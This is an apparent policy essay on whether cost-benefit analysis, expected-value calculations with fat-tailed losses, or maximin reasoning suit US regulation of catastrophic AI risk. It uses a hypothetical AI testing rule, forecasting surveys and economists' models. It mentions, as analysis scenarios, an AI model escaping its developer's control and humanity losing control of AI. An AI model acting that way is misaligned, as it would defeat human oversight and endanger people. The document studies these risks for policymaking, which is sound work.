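Break-even analysis can work when the uncertainty has bounds. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The agency should adopt the rule even if it has no idea where in that range they fall. Break-even analysis does not help when a technology offers $900 million in benefits and might do exceptionally serious harm with a probability that nobody can estimate.

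Upper and lower bounds on a rule's benefit show whether the rule is worth adopting only if both fall on the same side of its cost. The capability threshold in the invented example would cost $110 million a year. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the rule would prevent one in ten, the rule would pay for itself if the yearly chance of catastrophe was above 0.11%. If analysts could say only that this chance was between 0.02% and 2%, the benefit would be anywhere from $20 million to $2 billion a year, and the department could not tell whether it exceeded the cost.

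Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation, at least over the periods that matter to regulators, but he adds that exotic cases do arise. He leaves open whether AI catastrophe is one of them.

### How far estimates of AI catastrophe diverge

The best recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, skilled forecasters and the general public in May and June of that year. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people died within five years. Experts answered for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

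| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The choice of scenario changes the answer for 2050 and 2100 by a factor of five. Officials can watch how fast AI advances, so this part of the uncertainty will shrink with time.

Another survey defined catastrophe differently, so its results, which seem far more alarming, are not directly comparable. In late 2025, 272 international experts took part in a Delphi study, which surveys experts in several rounds so they can reconsider their answers. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. The study defined a catastrophe as something like a million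 deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the researchers' announcement, *New paper*, also lists "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion, and a million deaths is far fewer than a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found in its own survey that estimates depended on the size of the event. When it asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert put the chance at 62%, the median forecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. The same experts put the chance of the far larger disaster by that date at 1% to 5%. Much of the apparent disagreement about AI risk comes from people using the word "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes.

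Some of the disagreement is real, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an older exercise with 22 participants. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a difference of more than 160 times on the same question. Part of the gap comes from timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. The participants were also chosen because they disagreed, so their estimates will be more spread out than those of experts in general.

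Disagreement of this kind is weak evidence of deep uncertainty. Two doctors can give very different odds for the same patient because only one has read the relevant trial. Agreement would also prove little, since people who know nothing may copy one another, which was the third of Keynes's habits. A range of answers is not a bound in Sunstein's sense either, because the two groups' beliefs ranged from 0.12% to 20% and the true figure could lie outside that range.

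The department would need some reason to trust the survey's respondents before using their answers as bounds. The superforecasters among them have a record of accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the panel behind the 2026 survey, counts people as superforecasters if they were in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community, or were highly accurate on a public forecasting site. They earned that record mostly on geopolitical questions that were settled fairly soon, and nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100. The panel also makes predictions that researchers can check within months, such as $25 billion to $31 billion in reported US cybercrime losses for 2026, but accuracy on such questions may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe.

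On this evidence, the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is probably bounded, but the bounds are wide and poorly supported. A probability of zero would be hard to defend, and so would 90% by 2030. Between those extremes, an analyst could find a respectable source for almost any figure, whether it made the testing rule look good or bad.

The department also needs to know how much of the danger a rule would remove, but the surveys mostly estimate how large the danger is. The Delphi study comes closest to estimating that reduction. When its experts assumed pragmatic safety measures, they put only five of the 24 risks above 10%, down from 18. But that judgement covers a whole package of measures, and no one could work out the effect of a single testing rule from it.

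### Whether officials can decline to estimate

In September 2022 the Institute for Law & AI published two working papers that take opposite sides on this problem. In one, Phillips-Robins calls deep uncertainty an incoherent concept in practical policymaking. The argument starts from the obvious weakness of the betting argument, which is that people can refuse to bet. A pedestrian at a crossing can decline a bet on the traffic but must either cross or wait. Similarly, by not issuing its testing rule, the department would choose to leave the models untested. Phillips-Robins concludes that every policy implies a probability, so officials might as well state it and try to improve it.

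Some people would keep the idea of deep uncertainty but ignore far-fetched disasters. Phillips-Robins answers that officials can't decide what counts as far-fetched without using probabilities. Others point out that human judgements of probability are full of biases. Phillips-Robins replies that gut feeling and rules of thumb suffer from the same biases, and that officials who know about these biases can correct for them.

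Phillips-Robins is right that doing nothing is a choice, but an observer can learn much less from a choice than from a price. If the department adopted the $110 million rule in the example above, an observer could infer that it put the yearly chance of catastrophe above 0.11%. The department might actually believe the chance is 0.2% or 20%, or it might have no belief and be doing what the White House wants.

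Phillips-Robins also writes that if officials choose wrongly, "reality will make a book against them". The betting argument doesn't support this claim. A Dutch book is a loss however events turn out. The argument can provide only consistency, and an official whose probabilities are perfectly consistent can still cause a disaster because those probabilities are wrong.

In the other paper, *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the law professor Farber (2022) argues that deep uncertainty is real and gives runaway AI as an example. He draws on a classic experiment with two urns. The first holds half red balls and half blue, and the second holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. This is inconsistent under standard decision theory, because someone who avoids the second urn when betting on red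 must think it is less than half red, and should therefore choose it when betting on blue.

Farber thinks this caution can be reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models of a situation give completely different answers, people probably don't understand the situation, and the truth may match neither model, as if the urn also held green balls. In that case, averaging the worried group's 20% with the sceptics' 0.12% would give about 10%, a figure that neither group believes and that hides how little anyone knows.

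Farber would have agencies describe several scenarios and then use methods designed for cases where probabilities are unknown, such as stress-testing a policy against many possible futures. He admits that there are, if anything, too many such methods. This is a serious weakness in practice, because an agency could pick whichever method favoured the rule it already wanted, though it could do the same by choosing its own probabilities.

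The two papers agree more on policy than on theory. Phillips-Robins wants a written case alongside the numbers, since estimates of tiny chances of enormous losses can mislead. Farber would keep the usual calculations wherever an agency can make them with reasonable confidence. Both propose changes to Circular A-4 and would keep catastrophic risks within regulatory analysis.

### Harms that nobody has listed

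Under Knightian uncertainty, people at least know what might happen, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with frontier AI they don't. Drug regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage patients' livers, but they know what liver damage looks like and roughly what it costs. Climate scientists can measure temperature and sea level. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the shared definitions and reporting systems that let people count drug injuries, and frontier AI has little comparable.

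*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) says that people are uncertain both about what AI will do and about how likely each effect is. Carpenter and colleagues go further, arguing that people can't assign probabilities to events they can't list, because standard probability theory assigns probabilities to events that somebody can describe.

A broad question partly avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about any catastrophe that AI directly caused, whatever the mechanism, so they could answer without listing every route. Such a question can produce an estimate of the total danger, though perhaps a poor one. It is much less useful for estimating what a rule would prevent, because the department's tests would check for dangers that someone had already thought of, such as help with making a pathogen. A model could pass them all and still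 do harm in a way nobody had imagined.

An unfinished list of harms is therefore a good reason to distrust both the benefit estimate for any particular safety rule and, equally, worst-case planning, since officials can't prepare for a worst case they haven't thought of. Carpenter and colleagues would still use numbers. They propose that teams keep writing detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each one, though they accept that this cannot remove the problem entirely.

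### What Circular A-4 allows when probabilities are missing

The 2003 text of Circular A-4 already provides for unknown probabilities. When the science is too uncertain to assign them, an agency can "present discrete alternative scenarios without assessing the relative likelihood of each". It should add any information that helps readers judge which scenario is most likely. If the uncertainty could change the conclusion about net benefits, the agency should consider doing more research before making the rule. It can treat waiting as a formal alternative, but it must recognise that delay and research also have costs.

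The department could use this provision for the catastrophe estimate in its testing rule. It would set out the rule's costs and effects in several possible futures, such as one in which no model turns out to be dangerous, one in which terrorists use a model to make a pathogen, and one in which a model escapes its developer's control. If the rule's effects exceeded $1 billion a year, the department would presumably still have to give probability distributions for things it could estimate, such as the cost of a test. The analysis would have no single figure for net benefits, but outsiders could still check its comparison of thresholds, the miss rate and the cost of delay.

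The advice about delay is harder to apply. Sunstein points out that an agency that lacks the information to estimate a rule's benefits will usually also lack the information to estimate the cost of waiting. The circular also recommends research particularly where a decision involves irreversible or large upfront investments. That makes sense for a rule requiring factories to install expensive equipment. With AI, the irreversible step may be releasing a model, since a developer can cancel a testing programme but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The same reasoning would then favour acting early.

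Farber's main criticism is that the passage on scenarios gives agencies no guidance on building scenarios or using the results. The criticism is fair, because the department could make the testing rule look wasteful by choosing three mild futures or essential by choosing three terrible ones, and it could defend either choice under the circular. It would then have no guidance on how to get from the scenarios to a decision.

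Farber proposes adapting wording from the federal guidelines on environmental impact statements, which many agencies and courts already know. The version in the Legal Planet post would require agencies to consider catastrophic outcomes, even ones that seemed unlikely, if the analysis had credible scientific evidence behind it and was not "pure conjecture". Agencies would consult OMB about methods and, at a minimum, describe alternative scenarios. The evidence requirement could cause trouble for AI rules. A laboratory test can show that a model gives useful help with a dangerous experiment, but a company opposing a rule would probably call any scenario about runaway AI conjecture.

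### A 2026 review that finds the method unsuitable

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct recent support for premise 2. It describes cost-benefit analysis as "poorly suited to safety-critical, high-uncertainty environments" and adds that the method struggles with effects on public goods and with harms that nobody can quantify.

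This judgement has little support. Ziosi and colleagues make it in one sentence and cite only IEC 31010:2019, an international standard on techniques for assessing risk. They do not report a case in which anyone tried cost-benefit analysis on a frontier AI decision and it failed. They are also writing mainly about choices inside companies, such as whether to deploy, delay or restrict a model.

A company may well neglect harm to the public, but a federal agency's impact analysis is supposed to count that harm, so the objection about public goods is much weaker for agencies. The objection about unquantifiable harms applies to both companies and agencies. But Ziosi and colleagues also write that the suitability for frontier AI of the whole range of decision techniques, including those designed for deep uncertainty, "remains largely untested".

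## Whether extreme losses defeat expected-value calculations

Premise 2 could hold even if analysts had reliable probabilities. Analysts value an uncertain harm at its expected value, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. If the distribution of losses has a fat enough tail, that average depends mostly on losses so rare that nobody has ever recorded one.

### How a fat tail moves the average

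Share prices have fat tails, as do pandemics, wars and earthquakes. Phillips-Robins notes that between 1871 and 2021 the S&P 500 index rose by as much as 50.3% in a month and fell by as much as 26.4%. If the monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest rise in those 150 years would have been about 16% and the largest fall about 15%.

Suppose every accident with an AI model costs at least $1 million, and the chance of one costing more than x million dollars is x^(-a). The exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare. If a is 2, a loss ten times larger is 100 times rarer. If a is 0.9, it is only about eight times rarer. To calculate the average loss, an analyst has to choose a maximum and count anything worse as a loss of that size.

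| Largest loss counted | Average loss if a = 2 | Average loss if a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 million | $11 million |
| $1 trillion | $2 million | $31 million |
| $1 quadrillion | $2 million | $70 million |

The last row is less absurd than it looks. US agencies commonly value reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per death prevented, a figure called the value of a statistical life. At that value, 100 million American deaths come to $1 quadrillion.

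When the tail exponent a is 2, the analyst's cap on losses hardly matters, although the tail is still fat. The average grows without limit as the cap rises only when a is 1 or less. At 0.9, for example, a loss ten times larger is only about eight times rarer. Better records would not solve this problem, because an agency with data on 1,000 such accidents would almost certainly have seen no losses above $1 trillion, yet counting those losses more than doubles the average.

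Experts' guesses about AI imply a very fat tail. By the median estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 is only 12 to 62 times less likely than one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Yet the larger death toll is more than 16 million times the smaller one. It would be a mistake to fit a curve to these answers, because the question about the smaller event also covers costly events that kill nobody. But if the answers are roughly right, nearly all the expected deaths come from the largest disasters. The number of people alive limits how many AI could kill, but an analyst who also counts the people who would never be born would put the maximum loss much higher.

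### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known version of this problem comes from the economics of climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, presented a "dismal theorem" under which the expected value of protection against a catastrophe can grow without limit. He listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen other dangers whose worst outcomes might be as bad, though he thought climate change was the most pressing.

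The theorem starts from a forecast of how much people will consume in about two centuries. Suppose that growth in consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale, follows a bell curve. If forecasters know how wide the curve is, its tails are thin, so terrible outcomes become rare too quickly to add much to the average.

In practice, forecasters estimate the bell curve's width from a limited number of observations. Because the true curve may be wider than their data suggest, their forecast is a blend of many bell curves, some of them very wide. The wide curves supply almost all the probability far from the centre, so the blend has a fat tail even though no single curve does. The tail becomes less fat with more observations, but it stays fat for any finite number of them.

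Risk aversion then gives bad outcomes more weight, because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Weitzman begins with a standard formula in which the value of an extra unit of consumption is C^(-η), where C is consumption relative to today and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to 1% of today's level.

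The final step multiplies the probabilities by these values. As outcomes get worse, the probability shrinks in inverse proportion to a power of the fall in log consumption, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with that fall. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so one guaranteed unit of future consumption has an infinite expected value. Read literally, this result implies that people today should give up nearly everything to secure a little for their descendants.

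Weitzman made the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption. He derived the floor from a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. He proved that the expected value of future consumption rises without limit as this figure rises. In his example, there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If the figure is 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the danger. The same formula gives 33% for a figure of 100 and 98% for 10,000. Estimates for individual lives are roughly 100 times yearly consumption, but nobody knows the right figure for a civilisation.

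### How special the assumptions are

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs two strong assumptions. The tail must be very fat, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. He found the second assumption unrealistic. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth. Under Weitzman's standard formula, society should pay no matter how small the chance of a collision, even one in a number with a million zeros.

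Nordhaus also looked in economic history for a tail fat enough to produce an infinite answer. He measured falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than 15%, the exponent corresponding to *a* in the accident example was about 4.2. He calculated that even an exponent of 3 would produce an infinite answer only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

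His evidence is weaker for the worst disasters. Where output fell by more than 70%, the exponent was about 2.4, and by the same calculation a risk aversion of about 3.4 would be enough. That is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, takes from research in macroeconomics and finance. Most of the largest disasters in Nordhaus's data were also wars or commodity shocks in single countries. Those countries could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, but a global AI catastrophe might leave nobody to send it.

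Nordhaus offers regulators a practical test of whether very unlikely events should affect a decision, which he illustrates with building codes. Officials might first ignore earthquakes with less than a 1% chance of happening in a year and conclude that nobody should build within 100 metres of a fault. They could then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance soon stops changing, they can safely ignore even rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, they have the problem that Weitzman described.

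The Commerce Department could run the same test on its hypothetical AI testing rule by raising the cap on the size of the losses it counts. Whether the rule is worth its cost might well depend on that cap, but the choice between versions of the rule would depend on it less. In the invented example, a reliable capability threshold costs less than the compute threshold and catches a larger number of dangerous models. If the models are equally dangerous, the capability threshold is better wherever the department sets the cap.

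### Putting a limit on the value of survival

Pindyck accepts that forecasts of warming may have fat tails but denies that anything is worth an infinite amount. Consumption near zero usually means death, and people put a large but finite value on avoiding death. He therefore assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising once a disaster is bad enough.

He compares two forecasts of warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C, but the thin-tailed forecast gives a 0.7% chance of at least 10°C, while the fat-tailed one gives 4.1%. He deliberately assumes severe damage, with 10°C destroying 91% of consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, his formulas give the following results.

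| Warming at which the value stops rising | Consumption lost by then | Expected value of an extra unit, thin tail (today = 1) | Expected value of an extra unit, fat tail (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No limit | 100% | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed forecast justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one, because it gives a higher chance of 2°C or 3°C of warming and the extremes now count for less. A fat tail therefore does not always justify more precaution, and a strict policy can be justified without one. Pindyck argues that a small but significant chance of catastrophe is enough if preventing it would bring a large benefit.

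His limit makes the answer finite, but the answer still depends heavily on where the limit is set. Moving it from 5°C to 15°C more than doubles the fat-tailed result, and nobody has data on how people would value consumption after losing nine-tenths of it. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote that analysts can remove the infinity and still be left with a huge number that depends on a limit they don't understand. Phillips-Robins likewise thinks a limit is better than giving up, but would not let officials rely on the resulting number alone. In a later exchange with both critics, Weitzman (2011) said he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the technical form he had given them. By then the practical disagreement was fairly small, since all three economists wanted analysts to study extreme outcomes closely.

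### More than one catastrophe

Governments face several possible catastrophes and cannot spend most of their income on each. Pindyck gives the example of 12 dangers, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if it were the only one, for a total of 120% of GDP.

Martin and Pindyck (2015) work out what to do instead in *Averting Catastrophes*. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen, and each would halve future consumption. If society faced only one, people would pay up to 33% of their consumption to avert it. Facing both, they would pay up to 40% to avert either one alone, because the other will make them poorer and each extra unit of consumption will matter more. But they would pay only up to 60% to avert both, less than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate amounts.

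Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself because it is worth 40%. But once society has paid for one, the second is worth only 33% of what remains, so society should avert one catastrophe and accept the other. With three dangers, it can be best to avert the two lesser ones and accept the worst. Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real dangers, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. Which ones society should avert depends in a complicated way on its patience and its aversion to risk, as a chart in Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* illustrates.

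None of this matters much for a single small rule such as the AI testing rule, which would cost about 0.0004% of US GDP. The usual comparison of costs and benefits works well at that scale unless there are a great many such rules. The same issues matter a lot for a programme that takes several per cent of GDP, which somebody would have to weigh against programmes for other dangers. An agency responsible for one threat is badly placed to do that. OIRA at least sees drafts from the whole government, though it too normally reviews them one at a time.

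### What the theorem implies about procedure

The dismal theorem does not support a national-security bypass. It concerns the expected value of future consumption, and Nordhaus points out that it contains no policies. A Pentagon analyst and a Commerce Department analyst who used the same forecast and the same attitude to risk would get the same infinite answer.

An infinite expected loss also may not help either analyst choose, because the calculation cannot rank having a rule against not having one if the expected loss is infinite in both cases. Nordhaus observes that if an asteroid could do unlimited damage but no available policy would prevent the worst collisions, those collisions should not affect the choice of policy. The remedies may have fat tails too. A rule that delayed AI models might, for example, delay a vaccine in a severe pandemic. Weitzman asked how to compare the worst outcomes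 of climate change with those of nuclear power or of deliberately engineering the climate, and admitted that he didn't know.

Weitzman warned governments against abandoning cost-benefit analysis because of the theorem, but also against dismissing the theorem and carrying on as usual. He thought its importance should be judged case by case. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, similarly found no universal rule for when to apply cost-benefit analysis. An agency could follow this advice within ordinary review by publishing its results under several limits on the largest loss and saying whether its decision changes.

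### Very small probabilities

Expected values can mislead even without a fat tail, because a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. Phillips-Robins imagines an official choosing between an air-pollution programme that will probably save a few thousand lives and research with a tiny chance of preventing human extinction. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion or more. At that figure, a $110 million rule would be worth its cost if it reduced the probability of extinction by one in five million. Nobody could check whether a rule had achieved that reduction, and an agency could claim it for almost any rule.

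Phillips-Robins answers that officials should also use what they know about government programmes in general, and give that broader experience more weight the less reliable an estimate is. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the analysis. In some statistical models, larger claims are discounted so heavily that the expected benefit falls as the claimed benefit rises.

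The problem of multiplying extreme losses by tiny probabilities is milder for AI catastrophe as a whole than people often suppose, because experts' estimates are closer to one in a hundred than to one in a billion. The problem returns when the department tries to estimate how much of the danger a single testing rule would remove.

### What the calculation gives for AI

Federal agencies have neglected catastrophes mainly by leaving them out of their cost-benefit calculations. In 2022, Phillips-Robins wrote that no public regulatory assessment had tried to value the prevention of bioterrorism or the regulation of hostile AI. Economists who include catastrophes often find that governments should do far more to prevent them.

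In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on catastrophic risk, even without giving special weight to future generations. Longtermists, who do give them that weight, also want humanity to do much more to prevent catastrophes. But one of their prominent arguments implies that humanity should reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as extinction, even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments cannot adopt that argument and do not need it to justify the additional spending.

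Their main calculation concerns a package of measures that would cost up to $400 billion and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. They chose cautious assumptions, including a low value of a statistical life, the highest discount rate that OIRA recommends, and a benefit that arrives only at the end of a decade. The package narrowly passes a cost-benefit test, but the risk reduction is an educated guess, and the package may include measures that would fail by themselves. In Britain, which has about a fifth of the US population and uses a much lower value of a statistical life, the same package would fail badly unless other countries shared the cost.

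In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than US GDP per head. He then asks how much of that sum is worth spending, given that spending may not be very effective at reducing the risk.

In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, and with no weight given to future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Jones calculated the first two rows of the table below, and the others follow from his equation.

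| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk below about 0.24% | Nothing |
| Discount rate of 7% a year instead of 1% | About 10% |
| A year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the avoidable risk, instead of half | Nothing |

The discount rate matters, but less than the size of the risk and the effect of spending on it. Even at 7%, the higher of the two rates in the restored Circular A-4, the best level of spending is many times what anyone now spends. Gilson (2026) reports that when Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP but was zero in about a third of them.

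The spread in the expert estimates is therefore a problem, because it changes how much spending the calculation supports. In Jones's baseline model, the median expert's 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress would justify no spending, while the 1% chance under rapid progress would justify almost 16% of GDP. The comparison is rough because the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a shorter period than Jones's model covers, and about the death of more than a tenth of humanity rather than extinction.

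Jones also has no data on how well safety spending works, so his result is better evidence for substantial spending than for any particular share of GDP. At 15.8% of GDP, the interaction between catastrophes that Martin and Pindyck describe becomes too important to ignore. Jones allows for other dangers only as a possible adjustment to the discount rate, and expects them to make little difference if they are small.

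Expected-value calculations do not always favour caution. Jones modelled how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year, and found that quite large risks could be worth taking if AI also lengthened lives. That model compared using AI with going without its benefits. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a later extension, adds the options of pausing to work on safety and growing by other means, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. As with federal rules, the result depends heavily on which alternatives the analyst includes.

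### Newer models of AI regulation

Economists have since applied similar reasoning to narrower questions that a regulator might face. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider a developer who thinks a model is less dangerous than the rest of society does. A tax equal to the expected harm would not solve the problem, because the regulator cannot see what the developer believes. They find that the regulator should instead either allow immediate release or require a trial with a limited number of users, whose results determine whether the model is approved or withdrawn.

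This calculation of expected welfare supports something like the department's testing rule, but it has two limits when applied to catastrophic risk. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for very large harms but assume that their expected size is finite, which excludes the case that worried Weitzman. They also find trials most useful when a release can be reversed, but a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

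Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where an AI company should find the computing power for extra safety research. In the starting scenario, which covers 18 months of very rapid progress, the company uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. Gan then moves computing power from customers to safety, mostly early in the period. Customers receive 11.5% less service than they would have, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.

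Those probabilities are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the size of the fall is not a forecast. Gan also ran the model with a starting risk of 25%, which fell to 14%. In both cases, the same condition determined whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power. Two officials whose estimates of the danger differed by a factor of three could therefore still agree on which of the two should give it up.

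## When worst-case reasoning is justified

Officials who distrust both the probabilities and the averages could compare only the worst outcomes. The best-known rule of this kind is maximin, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Premise 3 of the bypass argument is that worst-case reasoning works better than cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic AI risk.

Sunstein borrows an example that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave in 2006. If you choose option A, someone will either give you $100 or shoot you. If you choose option B, you will get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Being shot is worse than a slap on the wrist, so maximin favours B, and most people would probably choose B too.

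The choice looks less obvious once the probabilities are known. Sunstein points out that A might be better if it almost always paid the $100, with a one-in-ten-million chance of a bullet, while B almost always led to the slap. A could be better even if B were sure to pay its $50. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-ten-million chance of death counts as a $1 loss, and an extra $50 would justify a risk of up to one in 200,000. People who knew only that the risk was far above or far below that threshold could still choose between A and B, so maximin is useful when they can't tell whether the risk is above or below it.

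### Gardiner's conditions

Gardiner did not recommend maximin for every decision. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The person choosing cares little about the gains that the cautious option gives up.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances and thought the case for it was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree.

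An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be unacceptable in Rawls's sense. A $100 billion accident, which some surveys also count as a catastrophe, would not, because a rich country can recover from it. The condition that probabilities be unknown is only partly met, since the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is probably bounded.

The threat is realistic enough. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, cite surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of humanity losing control of future AI, resulting in extinction or something similar, at 19%. Even the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's older exercise put the chance at about one in 800 by 2100. Phillips-Robins objects that a test of realism brings back the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid. For example, a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable,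 while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory might not. He is right, but officials need much less information to decide that a danger is not negligible than to calculate an expected loss. They can often decide using a rough lower bound on the probability.

Whether the lost gains matter depends on the rule. An incident-reporting rule would require developers to tell the government when a model caused serious harm or nearly did. They would lose some staff time and perhaps some secrecy. A ban on training frontier models would cause far greater losses. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

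| Question | Incident reporting | Ban on training frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Do people lack reliable probabilities? | Partly | Partly |
| Is the worst outcome unacceptable? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the threat realistic? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the lost gains matter little? | Yes | No |
| Would the rule remove the worst outcome? | No | Only if every country stopped |

The last row raises a problem for strict maximin, though it is not one of Gardiner's conditions. Suppose the Commerce Department adopts its hypothetical testing rule. A model could still pass every test and cause a catastrophe, so the worst outcome with the rule is a catastrophe plus $110 million a year in testing costs, compared with a catastrophe alone without it. An official who compared only these two outcomes would reject the rule, and would reject incident reporting for the same reason. Phillips-Robins describes a similar problem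 with pandemics, where many policies reduce the danger but none rules out the worst case.

Gardiner's own principle is looser because it calls for efforts to avoid the worst case, not a guarantee, so it can support a testing rule. But officials who follow it have to judge which efforts reduce the danger most, which means judging probabilities.

People who accept Gardiner's conditions can also apply them badly. He thought genetically modified crops met them, and the political scientist Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. On climate change, Gardiner thought the cost of stabilising emissions was manageable, while Sunstein thinks strict maximin would mean far higher energy prices and probably more unemployment and poverty. The same dispute would arise over any AI rule that noticeably slowed development.

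Other philosophers have doubted that Gardiner found the right basis for precaution. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to him, describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that they cannot be ranked from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases precaution on aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities. People can reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds, and can focus more on the worst case without ignoring the others. A regulator who took this view could support the testing rule because it made a catastrophe less likely, without having to show that the uncertainty was deep.

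### Tokson's case for maximin and McGinnis's case against regulation

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) calls AI "a prime example" of a technology that suits maximin. He was answering commentators who thought governments should not act on catastrophic AI risks that nobody could quantify. He argues that AI's future is uncertain, that most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe, and that meaningful regulation is therefore better than waiting.

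His evidence about experts is weaker than he suggests. He cites a survey in which a majority put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance by 2100 of a catastrophe well short of extinction at 10% if AI progressed rapidly, but 2% if it progressed slowly. Either figure is high enough to make the threat realistic, so his argument still holds.

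Tokson also thinks people can roughly estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that someone will build an AI more capable than humans, that its goals will conflict with human interests, and that it will then destroy humanity. To estimate the last probability, they might look at other species, which have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet's ecosystems.

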